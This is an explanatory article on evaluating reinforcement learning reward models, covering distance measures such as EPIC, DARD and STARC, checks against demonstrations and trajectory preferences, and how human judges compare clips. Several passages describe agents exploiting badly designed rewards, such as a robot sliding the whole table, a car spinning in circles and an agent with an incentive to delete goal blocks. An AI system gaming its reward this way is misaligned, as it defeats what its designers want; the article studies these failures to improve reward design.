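# Evaluating Reward Models Against Expert Demonstrations and Trajectory Preferences

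## Judging a reward model when the true reward is unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from a numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In an Atari game, the designer can use the points scored as the reward. Driving well has no such score, so engineers write an approximate reward function by hand or fit one to human data. Either kind of approximation is a reward model, and the one being tested is the candidate. The true reward is the function that would express exactly what the person wants. Testing a candidate would be easy with the true reward, but engineers need a candidate because they don't have the true reward.

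### Basic terms, with a car as the example

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going), a set of actions (steer, brake), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

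G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training looks for an optimal policy, meaning one whose return is highest on average.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example from Knox and MacGlashan. A car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for a return of 0, or crash for a return of −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Many people would rather stay at home than accept one crash in ten trips. For them the function is wrong, even though it ranks the three individual trajectories in the order they would choose.

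People can give two kinds of evidence about what they want without writing a reward function. A demonstration is a trajectory an expert produces by doing the task, here a recorded trip by a good driver. A trajectory preference is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better, or that they are equally good.

A casual check can easily miss a fault in a reward model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a model that learns from human drivers. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the model learns to reward braking when the light is on. Its rewards look fine on the recorded trips, but a policy trained on them would probably be unsafe because the light was never the reason for braking. Michaud and colleagues want to catch such faults before training a policy, and certainly before deploying it. They also suspect that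 a goal is often easier to inspect than the behaviour that serves it. For example, a passenger may know that the car is going to the airport without being able to predict any of the driver's turns. If this conjecture is right, the fault becomes harder to find once a policy has been trained on the reward model.

### Training an agent to see what happens

The usual way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the trajectories (rollouts) that the policy produces. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. Designing rewards by hand usually works in a similar way. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most practitioners adjust a reward function by trial and error, guided by how the agents they train on it behave. The approach is appealing because behaviour is what people ultimately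 care about.

The method takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run. It can also be dangerous. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that in driving or health care, an evaluator often cannot run an experimental policy just to test it.

Money and caution could solve those problems, but the result would still depend on both the quality of the reward and the success of the training. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that a good reward model can look bad because of a brittle algorithm, poor settings or chance during training. An engineer who sees the car weave across the road therefore cannot tell whether to fix the reward or the training.

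A bad reward model can also look good. Gleave and colleagues give the case of a user who ranks three reachable states A, B, C in that order, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, and the evaluator is satisfied. But if the agent is moved to a setting where it can't reach A, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. They show a similar problem in a three-by-three gridworld (a toy environment of square cells) with two reward functions called Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. When the agent can slip sideways, the optimal policy under Cliff switches to another row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid a drop with a penalty of 4. Rollouts without slipping would never reveal this difference.

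In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues showed that a reward model can look good or bad depending on which policy the evaluator examines. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. One of the reward-learning methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy alongside the reward model. For two versions of this method, those policies had average returns of −5.43 and −5.05 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward itself. But new policies trained from scratch on the two finished reward models had average returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. The reward models were apparently reliable only along the routes that the original policies took.

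Muslimani and colleagues also describe the risk of reward overfitting. A practitioner who keeps adjusting the reward until the trained agent behaves as intended has fitted that reward to one algorithm in one environment, and may have to start again when either changes.

### Why the raw numbers say little

Even if the true rewards are known, comparing the candidate's rewards with them cannot replace the training. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) notes that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, so finding a state where two functions give different rewards does not prove that they conflict.

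Two harmless changes matter most. Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Designers use shaping to speed up learning. If the potential rises as the car nears its destination, the agent gets a reward on every stretch of road instead of only on arrival. These extra rewards do no harm because their intermediate terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁) added by the first. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as T grows, and −Φ(s₀) is the same for every trajectory that begins in the same state, so over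 a long enough run the returns of these trajectories all shift by the same amount and keep their order.

This table uses the car example again. One column doubles all the returns and then applies shaping with a potential of 5 at the starting state. The last column changes only the crash.

| Behaviour | Original return | Doubled and shaped | Crash made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 15 | 10 |
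| Nine safe drives in ten, one crash | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Parked | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −105 | −100 |

Doubling and shaping change every number but leave the ranking of policies the same. Making the crash worse changes only one outcome, but a policy that was worth following now scores lower than the parked car. Yet the straight-line distance from the original, taken over the three single trajectories, is 50 for the harmful change and about 55 for the harmless one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows how extreme this mismatch can be. Multiplying a reward function by a huge constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function shrunk almost to zero is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

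Other additions to the reward lack this guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that any transformation other than potential-based shaping and positive rescaling may yield suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to bonuses that were not derived from a potential function. For example, a bonus for every metre driven towards the destination, with no penalty for metres driven away, rewards a car for driving in circles.

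*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or trajectory comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. In one example, Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model in a gridworld where the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The model instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise, so its outputs were badly wrong when the world contained a second goal block. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true reward, with one goal block or two. A reward model can therefore be wrong and still produce good behaviour, but Michaud and colleagues also describe where this one would fail. If the world contained an object that deleted the goal blocks when touched, the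 agent would have an incentive to touch it.

### Measuring the distance to a known true reward

A sensible comparison therefore has to strip out shaping and scale first. Three distance measures do this, each a response to the one before.

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. For each transition, it takes the reward, subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state, and subtracts a constant that centres the result. Anything a potential adds to the reward also enters those averages, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scale because correlation does. In the gridworld, a sparse reward and a shaped, rescaled copy of it look very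 different but have distance 0, while Path and Cliff have distance 0.27, a difference that did not show up in the rollouts. If the sample covers the transitions the optimal policies make, a small distance also limits regret, which is the return lost by following the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward.

EPIC's weakness is that its averages pair each state with next states drawn independently of it, whether or not the agent could get from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across the room. A learned reward model isn't trained on such impossible transitions, so its output for them is close to arbitrary. In their tests on a simulated robot arm, with transitions sampled from random actions, EPIC ranked two learned models in the wrong order. It placed a model trained on preferences slightly nearer to the true reward (0.165) than a model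 trained by regression on reward values (0.182), but policies trained on the preference model earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression model.

Wulfe and colleagues' own measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves, which keeps the comparison close to transitions that can happen. It ordered the same two models correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. Someone must supply the transition model, though, and the environment must keep behaving as that model predicts after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the differences in reward.

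STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that standardise each reward function, divide it by its size, then measure how far apart the results are. The standardising step removes shaping and a third harmless change, which redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way in the given environment, and that it gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. EPIC gives no lower bound because it ignores how the environment behaves. Where actions change nothing, for example, even a terrible reward function causes no regret. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

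In larger environments, an evaluator has to estimate the distance by sampling, which makes the theory less reassuring. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy, though the exact distance is 0. Their estimate for the reversed reward was 1.7. They attribute the error to noise that adds up instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked the candidates in the expected order, but in later tests Wang and colleagues found that STARC scored a shaped copy well below the original.

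### Checking against evidence that people can give

All three measures compute a distance from the true reward, so they require knowing it. This is the main obstacle to using them, and better estimation would not remove it. A benchmark's creator writes the true reward and hides it from the learning algorithm, so these distances are good tools for comparing algorithms on benchmarks. But Michaud and colleagues object that people learn reward functions precisely when they cannot specify the true one, so EPIC on its own gives little insight into a reward model in real use.

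Gleave and colleagues concede that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and they suggest two alternatives. Benchmark builders can train a stand-in reward on a large body of human data and measure distances from that, though this leaves open how to check the stand-in. Or an evaluator can compare reward models from different methods and data sets and put more trust in the larger clusters of similar models. Clustering seems a weak test of any single model, because many models could share the same mistake. For example, if every driver in the data had a dashboard light, many methods could learn to reward the light.

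The alternative is to check the candidate directly against demonstrations or trajectory preferences. A person who could never write the true reward for driving can still drive the route, or watch two recordings and pick the better one. The evaluator computes the candidate's returns on those trajectories and checks whether they agree with the person, for example, whether the preferred trajectory gets the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures this agreement. The check doesn't require the true reward, and its simplest form doesn't require any training.

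How much a person's preferences can reveal about a reward model depends on which trajectories the person judges. Skalse and colleagues warn that results on a test set support a reward model only for the kind of data the set contains, and that training an agent on the model pushes behaviour away from that data. The cautious driver who would rather stay at home than risk one crash in ten trips agrees with the original reward function on all three single trajectories. The disagreement appears only when the driver compares the parked car with the policy that crashes one time in ten.

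## Why demonstrations and comparisons are easier to obtain than the true reward

A driver can say within seconds that staying parked is better than crashing on one trip in ten. Writing the reward function behind that judgement takes much more work. The engineer has to list everything that matters about a drive, measure each item and put them all on one scale. The function also has to give the right answer in situations nobody thought of.

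### What goes into a true reward

The true reward for even an ordinary car trip depends on many factors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists factors including progress to the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists have different interests, and the weight each deserves can vary by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right behaviour also depends on the weather and the driving environment.

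Each item is hard to measure. The share of the route covered is an obvious but inadequate measure of progress. Suppose one taxi service drops every passenger halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. A better measure would need to account for what the passenger could do at the drop-off point, which matters more to someone collecting urgent medicine than to someone buying a snack. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in jail, and these have no common unit. Late braking frightens passengers even when it is safe, but surveying them after every trip would be disruptive and produce biased answers.

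Engineers usually combine the items as a weighted sum. An outcome missing from the sum has no effect on the reward. If two items overlap, the sum counts the same harm twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover the same dent. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money so that no separate weights are needed. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure used to price small reductions in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they offer no finished reward function for driving.

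Reward functions can still fail in situations their designers did not foresee. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) cite a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table but learned to slide the whole table. A simulated car rewarded for high speed on a highway learned to spin in circles. Both reward functions probably looked reasonable to the people who wrote them.

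### How specialists get it wrong

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they could find from top robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, wrote to the authors for missing details, and could estimate returns for nine. In one check, they compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher return.

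Another check measured how much risk each function tolerates. It finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the returns from the earlier car example, 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. That function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If a full trip is 10 km and every crash happens halfway, a car at that threshold covers five full trips and one half trip per crash, or 55 km. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine published functions and compared the results with crash rates for American drivers. Even the strictest function favoured driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

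Some of these findings are less serious than they sound. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Engineers also have a reason to penalize crashes lightly, because a learner that faces a severe penalty from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that an engineer can define the true penalty separately and phase it in as the policy improves.

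Few of the papers seem to have separated shaping rewards from the true reward. Thirteen of the 19 used shaping, for example by penalizing lane changes. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight identified which rewards were shaping. The engineers may have known that a crash is worse than their reward functions implied, but if so, nobody had written the true reward down.

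In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested specialists on a task simple enough to have a known right answer. Their gridworld, Hungry-Thirsty, has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

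Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, each had an hour to write a reward function and choose the algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it did the task as well as the best policy under the correct one. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so 53% of the participants had failed to specify the task.

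One participant assigned these rewards:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest, but the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 at almost every step and avoids the −1 the agent would risk by getting thirsty on the way to the food. Most participants (83%) rated the states one at a time, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

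Trial and error didn't reliably help. Of the 22 participants in Booth and colleagues' study who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a function that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded function scored 138,092 and the submitted function scored 1,031. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

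The study used a single toy task, and passing an in-depth course was enough to count as an expert. Participants could also win a bonus if their trained agent finished in the top ten, so some may have thought of the reward function as a training aid. Still, they knew the goal exactly and had only four numbers to set. Booth and colleagues note that for many tasks, stating the goal is itself hard. An engineer working on a real car has to state the goal before turning it into rewards.

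### What people have to do instead

Demonstrators and judges don't have to assign numerical scores. A demonstrator has to know how to do the task, while a judge only has to assess the outcome, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. This lets more people help. Muslimani and colleagues describe the usual situation as a collaboration in which a domain expert knows the task but lacks the training to define a reward function.

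A single easy judgement can expose a bad reward function. Almost anyone would choose a car that stays parked over one that is certain to crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked did not match that preference.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known figures for the time and money that comparisons take. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences for each task, then compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours. The experiments used 700 answers for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The paper estimates that 5,000 answers cost about $36, based on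 five hours at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

With 700 comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in the robot tasks, but the Atari results were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they supplied themselves in under an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, and a person would find it hard to demonstrate one with a one-legged body. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people were much more consistent when comparing.

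These prices are a lower limit for many evaluations. The clips came from simulators, so the $36 doesn't cover robots, vehicles or the recording of real behaviour. The clips were also very short. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, so watching two complete car journeys would take far more than five seconds.

### Where the easier evidence falls short

A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if the judge can also declare a tie. A judge who takes three to five seconds per choice can make 720 to 1,200 choices an hour, but Ibarz and colleagues put the actual yield at only a few hundred bits an hour.

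Ranking trajectories takes many two-way comparisons. Twelve trajectories have 12! (about 479 million) possible orders, and log₂(12!) is about 28.8, so no procedure can guarantee the right order with fewer than 29 comparisons. Comparing every pair takes 66. Muslimani and colleagues warn that ranking too many trajectories is impractical for people.

Palan and colleagues describe demonstrations as more informative than preferences but less accurate. People who demonstrate a task on a robot arm usually have to steer it by remote control, often through an interface with fewer directions of movement than the arm has. Even a skilled demonstration can fail to show what the person wants. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they drove themselves.

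Palan and colleagues proposed DemPref, which uses demonstrations and comparisons to make up for each other's weaknesses. It gets a rough idea of the reward from a demonstration, then refines it with comparisons. They tested it in three simulators with computer-generated demonstrations. In a driving task, one demonstration and ten comparisons got as close to the true reward as 30 comparisons alone. Matching that combination took 35 comparisons in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. On the robot arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, which they attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations for that task.

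Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each used five demonstrations in one condition, and one demonstration plus 15 comparisons in the other. They judged that the second method trained the robot better, and they preferred using it. With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But participants did not rate the second method as easier. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or over 11 minutes for all 15. Since both conditions included a demonstration, the study doesn't show how well comparisons would work alone.

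Ibarz and colleagues tried using comparisons alone on nine Atari games. The agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration. When an agent makes no progress, its clips look much alike, so the judge has little basis for preferring one over another. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Weak demonstrations can also make results worse. This happened in Enduro, a racing game, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly. In Breakout, the player never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. Results were also worse when Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled the player's clips as better than the agent's early ones. Similarly, if an evaluator assumes the expert is always best, a candidate reward model that correctly gives a higher return to better play would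 look wrong. Judges also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

In the car example, comparisons narrow down the crash penalty more than a demonstration does. Let a safe drive be worth 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −c, where c is an unknown positive number. A safe drive is the best of the three outcomes for every value of c, so an expert's demonstration of one doesn't help determine how bad a crash is. Now suppose the expert would rather stay parked than take a drive with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1c must be less than 0, so c is greater than 90, and the original penalty of 50 was too small. If the expert would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance, 0.999 × 10 − 0.001c must be greater than 0, so c is less than 9,990, which still leaves a wide range of possible penalties.

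| Source | What it requires | What it reveals | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written true reward | Every relevant outcome, measured and put on one scale | The return of any behaviour | Nothing about the goal, if the function is correct |
| Demonstration | A person who can do the task, with adequate controls | One full example of behaviour the expert chose | How bad the alternatives are, and whether the expert wants the agent to act the same way |
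| Single comparison | A person who can recognize the better of two trajectories | Which one is better, or that they are equal | How much better it is, and how other trajectories rank |
| Ranking of 12 trajectories | The same skill, and time for at least 29 two-way comparisons | The order of all 66 pairs | The size of the gaps, and how behaviour outside the 12 ranks |

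## Collecting trajectories and comparisons for the test

A test set for a driving reward needs recordings of bad driving as well as good. If every recorded car drives well, the test can't show how the candidate reward scores a crash. The evaluator also has to decide how many recordings to use, who will compare them and what to ask those people.

### Where the trajectories come from

Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour, because a set drawn from one region of states and actions may miss faults elsewhere. They suggest using agents partly trained on different reward functions, human demonstrations, or policies that imitate demonstrations.

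They tried this in Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. The reward was the task metric, the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent isn't hungry. They stopped training early, switched off random exploration and recorded the agents' behaviour. Then they sorted the recordings into three bands by return (1 to just under 30, 30 to just under 60, and 60 or more) and drew four at random from each, 12 in all. Returns ranged from 1 to 90, while an optimal policy averages about 96. They kept the starting state fixed because otherwise potential-based shaping could change a candidate's score.

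The three bands guarantee a range of skill but may not cover a range of faults, because all the agents were learning the correct goal. An agent fully trained on a bad reward function pursues the wrong goal skilfully, and a bad candidate is likely to overrate that behaviour. For Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used agents trained on different reward functions. For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers trained an agent that could vary its driving style and recorded 79 races. They grouped the races by car and obtained 118 comparisons running from aggressive to timid. Grouping by car presumably kept the car's power from deciding the comparisons.

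Examples of bad behaviour are hard to collect outside a simulator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, note that safety often rules out gathering many of them, and that building an accurate simulator can require a lot of real data. They replace recordings with imagined trajectories, which are lists of totals such as the number of critical Covid cases and the strictness of a lockdown. They leave open whether people can sensibly compare outcomes that may be physically impossible. These lists would also be of limited use for testing an existing reward model, because a model that takes states and actions as input can't score a list of totals.

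### How many to rank

A full ranking of 12 trajectories yields 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The judge may need fewer than 66 comparisons to produce the ranking, provided the preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Muslimani and colleagues assume transitivity.

To find out whether 12 is enough, they scored 54 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), first on 1,200 trajectories and then on smaller sets. Of these functions, 31 came from Booth and colleagues' study, and the rest were additions and variants. For each smaller size, they drew 50 sets and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the scores matched those from the 1,200.

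| Trajectories | Pairs in a full ranking | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of τ means that a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of reward functions come out in the same order. With 12 trajectories, that share averages about 91%, so roughly one pair in 11 is reversed. In a draw one standard deviation below the average, the share falls to 86%. Going from 12 trajectories to 25 cuts the standard deviation by about two-thirds, but it takes much more judging. Guaranteeing a full ranking requires at least 84 comparisons for 25 trajectories and at least 29 for 12.

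These figures are probably optimistic for a test with people. The preferences came from the task metric, so they contained no mistakes. The environment was only a four-by-four grid. Some of the 54 functions were linear transformations of others, and a positive linear transformation doesn't change the TAC, so the collection was less varied than its size suggests. Twelve trajectories may be a reasonable start for a small task, but this experiment doesn't show that 12 would be enough for driving.

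### Who judges, and what the answers mean

The obvious judge is the person whose preferences the reward is supposed to express, but researchers often judge the clips themselves. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, one author compared all 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips. For two simulated robots, the researchers converted existing ratings from six or seven people into pairs, with averages of 5,700 and 9,900 pairs per person. Rating clips takes less work than comparing pairs directly, since 100 rated clips yield 4,950 pairs, but one careless rating affects 99 of them.

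It is less obvious what a judge's answer measures. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the true rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of optimal. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is:

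regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

Here V\*(s) is the return an optimal policy would earn from state s onwards.

Suppose a car is five blocks from its destination. Each block driven gives a reward of −1, arriving gives 50, and there is no discounting, so V\*(start) is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, the car drives two blocks towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two blocks the wrong way and picks up a coin that gives a reward of 1.

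| Clip | Partial return | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |
| B: away from it, with a coin | −1 | 43 | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 |

The partial return and regret models both convert the difference d in A's favour into a probability of choosing A, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Partial return favours B, with d = −1 and a 27% probability of choosing A, whereas regret favours A, with d = 3 and a probability of 95%. If the judges choose A, an evaluator who compares only partial returns will mark even the true reward function as wrong on this pair.

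Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers measured prediction error by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57.

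The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Those losses correspond to a typical probability for the observed answers of about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. The participants had also been taught the reward function, which real judges wouldn't know.

The choice between the two models matters much less if judges see whole trajectories. When two trajectories start in the same state, end in a terminal state and involve no chance, V\*(start) is the same for both and V\*(end) is zero. Regret is then a constant minus the return, so both models rank the trajectories in the same order. This is a good reason to show complete trips instead of two-second clips, despite the extra viewing time. A recording that stops at a time limit meets the terminal-state condition only approximately.

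If a driver overtakes on a blind bend and no car happens to be coming, the trip may earn a high return even though the decision was bad. For such cases, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected value of the action, so a lucky result doesn't reduce the regret. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface. A judge who sees one lucky trip may be answering a different question from one who sees a sample of the policy's behavior.

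Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can steer these answers. Showing people the partial return or regret of each clip, or training them to follow one of these preference models, brought their choices close to the corresponding model. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others. Displaying the numbers requires the true reward, so in practice an evaluator can use only training and wording. When people had to apply their training to a new task, it no longer improved how well one of the models described their choices, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

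Judges may also try to teach the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones in three Atari games, partly because the judges tried to encourage useful steps, which produced misaligned reward models. Christiano and colleagues found the opposite with a simulated four-legged robot, where human labels beat simulated ones after judges were asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. In both studies, the labels reflected not only the quality of the behaviour but also someone's idea of how to train the agent. For a test, the evaluator should ask which behaviour is better, tell judges that they aren't training anything, and publish the exact question with the score.

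### How much judges disagree

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, had one person compare 1,000 pairs of simulated drone manoeuvres. A carefully hand-written reward function matched that person's choices on only 60.7% of the pairs that weren't ties, where guessing would match about 50%. In *MENTOR* (2024), which trained agents on tasks such as pushing an object with a robot arm, disagreement was lower: human answers differed from a scripted judge's on 10% to 20% of comparisons.

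The paper attributes the gap to human error, but this kind of figure could reflect either judges' mistakes or faults in the formula. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true return. A robot can score well and still look clumsy, and carelessness is unlikely to explain why several people made the same choice against the formula.

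Having the same person judge some pairs twice helps separate the causes of disagreement. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot behaviour, estimates annotation quality this way and treats differences between people as real differences in taste. If mistakes are independent, a judge who errs on 10% of pairs will give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Repeated judgments won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

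The display used to show trajectories can change how people judge them. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot movements in three interfaces. Some participants' answers were considerably more consistent across interfaces than others'. An evaluator who compares two candidates should therefore use the same interface for both.

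Judges are also more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than others. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* allows for judges who easily tell very different trajectories apart but struggle with similar ones. A test that only compared crashes with perfect trips would get reliable labels, but most candidates would pass it. Close pairs can separate good candidates from each other, but their labels are noisier, so they are the best ones to repeat.

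When there are several judges, the evaluator should score the candidate against each one before averaging. If half the judges like fast driving and half like gentle driving, their pooled answers could look like noise even if every judge were perfectly consistent.

### Whether to allow ties

Judges need a way to report that two trajectories are equally good. Of the 1,000 pairs in the drone study by Merk and colleagues, 76 were ties. If the annotator had been forced to choose, those labels would have been nearly random, and even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with about 38 of them.

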